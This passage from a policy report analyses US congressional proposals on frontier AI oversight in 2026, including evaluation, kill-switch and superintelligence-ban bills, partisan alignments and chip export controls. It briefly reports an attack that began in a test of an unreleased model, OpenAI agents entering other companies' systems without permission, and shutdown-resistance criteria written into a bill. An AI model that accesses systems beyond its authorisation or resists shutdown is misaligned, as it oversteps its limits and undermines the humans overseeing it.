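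Members of Congress, like voters, can be enthusiastic about AI and also support oversight. Obernolte talks about protecting innovation and keeping the United States ahead, and he is the chief sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, introduced a bill that does not address model testing but would make data centers pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need.

So the survey supports the claim that the parties in Congress disagree about AI and about how much government should do. To show how they divide on frontier AI oversight, someone would have to count the members for and against audits, incident reports or a power to halt a release, and nobody seems to have done that.

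### The main frontier proposals

| Proposal | Main sponsors or negotiators | How it could stop a model | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D), Marsha Blackburn (R) | No deployment unless the developer takes part in federal evaluation | Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Trahan rewriting it, November 2026 |
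| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Slowdown or shutdown order from the Homeland Security Department | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Senate draft on catastrophic risk | John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Government block on release, open to challenge in court | Talks stalled, September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced development | One committee in each chamber |

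Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. According to BillTrack50, the program would examine what models can do, whether they might act on their own and how close they are to superintelligence, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers that refused to take part could not deploy their models across state lines or abroad, including by releasing them as open source. Fines would start at $1 million a day, according to PolicyRisk.

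The department would send Congress a recommendation each year on how to oversee advanced AI, but it would not get a formal power to regulate developers. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nonetheless calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", because developers would face penalties for withholding information, and predicts that it would turn into active regulation. The point about penalties seems right, since a rule that keeps an uncooperative company's product off the market is a form of regulation. But the bill provides no new money, and without it the department would struggle to test software as complex as advanced AI.

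Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who nearly saved the moratorium on state AI laws, joined the bill as a sponsor in March 2026, so it has two Republican sponsors and one Democratic sponsor.

The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as a 269-page draft from Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk nearly matched the one in California's SB 53. Roll Call reported that developers could pay up to $1 million a day for violations.

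Many Democrats disliked the draft because it would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp reports in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* that a Democratic House commission on AI, led by Lieu and two colleagues, said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO labor federation and the American Civil Liberties Union also objected to preemption. House Republican leader Steve Scalise, who supports preemption, wanted to wait for a bill from the Energy and Commerce Committee.

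Some of the harshest criticism came from AI safety advocates. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Its president, Brad Carson, also co-founded the election network Public First. The ads suggest that the safety groups and the Democratic Party were not running one campaign, since they targeted the Democrat who had co-written the most detailed federal safety bill.

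The sponsors introduced a revised version on 23 July with five original cosponsors, and by mid-November it had 11, from both parties. Duties would grow with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring notes that the Commerce Secretary could use an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. That power would matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

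Lieu and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their kill switch bill the same day. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Homeland Security Department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

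The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the system earned at least $500 million from customers in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

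The Senate talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, the Republican leader, had the best chance of getting a bill to a vote, because Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz chaired the committee responsible. Their draft would have required developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reported that the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts.

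On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators to introduce the bill as early as the following week. In posts on the 14th, Trump called the danger a hoax. By the 29th the talks were at a standstill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz told them he wanted to move forward but that the senators had no agreement yet, and said, "I'm frustrated by that." Trump's posts may not have caused the standstill, since the senators had serious disagreements before he wrote them, Cruz had already canceled one markup before the August recess, and Cruz still said he wanted a bill two weeks after the posts.

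The House group also kept pushing after the posts. Two days after the main ones, ten members wrote to House leaders asking for urgent action on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) lists seven Democrats and three Republicans. The Republicans were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Signing was a small act of defiance by the three, and Speaker Johnson could ignore the letter without consequence. Solender reported that Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before it left for six weeks.

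### The superintelligence ban

Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on 23 and 24 September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and apply to any model trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Nobody could train or modify such a model, or deploy one not yet released, until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

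The bill defines superintelligence partly by what a model can do. Crowell & Moring lists several criteria, including speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already entered other companies' systems without permission. Depending on how many criteria a model must meet, a ban using this definition could affect models much closer to today's than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

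No Republican in Congress appears to back the ban. The supporters named in published accounts are Sanders, Casar, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona and Ro Khanna of California, who are all Democrats or vote with them. Steve Bannon signed a public statement for a conditional ban in 2025, but he is not a member of Congress. Of the federal proposals, the ban best fits the Democratic version of the claim.

However, the ban was not the Democratic position. Trahan, Lieu and Klobuchar were negotiating milder rules with Republicans. Months before Sanders introduced the ban, Mollenkamp described the party as split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

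Sanders found more Republican interest in an economic idea. In June he proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies and hold it in a fund for the public's benefit. Trump said he would discuss government stakes with the companies. Hawley disliked "big government" owning "Big Tech" but was open to paying for such a fund by taxing the companies. A Republican can share Sanders's anger about who profits from AI without wanting to halt its development.

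### The Democratic victory and the next Congress

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Jeffries is due to become speaker. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. Senate Democrats kept Schumer as leader on 1 December.

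The victory gave Democrats less reason to compromise in the House, but only slightly less in the Senate. With 259 seats, they can pass a House bill without Republican votes, while most Senate bills still need four Republicans. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to join them.

#### Trahan's rewrite

Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. It would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would also preempt only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules. If the federal rule required an audit every two years, for example, a state could still require one every year, which the July bill would not have allowed.

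Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. His hesitation is understandable, because a single national rule was the main thing that Republicans, and companies tired of state laws, would have received in exchange for accepting audits. Trahan's version keeps the audits but gives up most of the national rule. That change could satisfy the Democrats and safety groups who attacked her in June, so she may have gained more supporters in the House than she lost.

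Lieu is drafting his own testing and audit bill, which would also let states go further. But he does not object to preemption in principle. In December 2025 he said federal rules could replace state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard. That leaves some room for a deal with Republicans, although the two parties would have to agree on what is reasonable.

#### New groups and an argument over committees

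In November House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues list its co-chairs as Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, while the Associated Press, in a story carried by WFTV, reported that three Democrats announced it. The caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Members can join without committing to any particular rule, and a caucus has no power to send a bill to the floor.

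Democrats have also argued about who should write the bills. Before the election, Lieu privately asked his party's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI in the House. In October Jeffries declined to rule one out, but in November some incoming committee chairs lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint one with the House. Van Hollen would have let the existing committees keep working on near-term bills, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Wyden wanted to see the details first, and Sanders didn't endorse the idea.

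Cruz was defending the same kind of interest as the Democratic chairs when he opposed a separate committee. The dispute is therefore about committee powers and shows little about how either party views the danger. When he spoke of finding common ground on catastrophic risk, he also said that bipartisan conversations about the next Congress had begun.

The senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, Maria Cantwell of Washington, had published a framework in October on "catastrophic" AI risks, a term Cruz also uses, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. It would require developers to report the loss of control over an autonomous agent, among other incidents. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas to include in a bill or whether it should override state laws, CityNews reported.

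All the bills introduced since January 2025 will expire when the new Congress begins. Lieu wanted to pass the kill switch bill before then, but in late November it was still in committee.

### Chip exports moved faster

In December 2026, the AI measures closest to becoming law would restrict sales to China. By 4 December, the leaders and committee chairs responsible had approved adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

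The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and similarly powerful chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or another way to detect diversion. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines after a period of negotiation with allies.

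A year earlier Nvidia, with the White House's support, had lobbied successfully to keep a similar measure by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, out of the defense bill. Nvidia's position collapsed in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of one of its customers. American officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Huang acknowledged under questioning in early December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang said he had never believed the woman was a spy.

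The scandal helps explain the timing, but both parties had shown support before it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act in January. Republicans also had a tactical reason to act in December, because they could still write the terms themselves.

These bills show that many Republicans will restrict a powerful AI company when they see a threat from China. The bills are poor evidence of support for frontier AI oversight, because an American developer could obey every export rule without ever testing a model. Trump has also said he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so a Republican can vote to restrict at least those sales without contradicting him.

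Still, the same legislators sometimes propose both export controls and safety rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework included both limits on exports to China and licensing for American developers. The claim that Beijing is behind the American safety bills doesn't explain why the two senators also wanted to cut off China's supply of advanced technology.

### What "bipartisan" measures

Reporters and press releases usually call a bill bipartisan when it has a sponsor from each party. Hawley's evaluation bill, the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill all meet that definition, but a bill can meet it with only one Republican sponsor.

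The share of each party that supports a bill would be more informative. Obernolte and his 11 cosponsors were less than 3 percent of the House, and S. 2938 had three sponsors out of 100 senators, but most bills have few sponsors, so these numbers don't mean that everyone else was opposed. A roll-call vote would show each party's support, but the votes Congress has held were about other subjects. The House passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate deepfakes, by 409 votes to 2. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. The 99–1 vote against the moratorium was about the powers of the states.

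Congress has not yet passed a bipartisan law on frontier AI oversight. Even if it did, the law might not reflect broad support in both parties. For example, in 2027 a bill could clear the Senate's 60-vote hurdle with the votes of every Democrat and four Republicans. If Trump signed it, its supporters could fairly call it bipartisan, although 40 of the 44 Republican senators might have voted against it.
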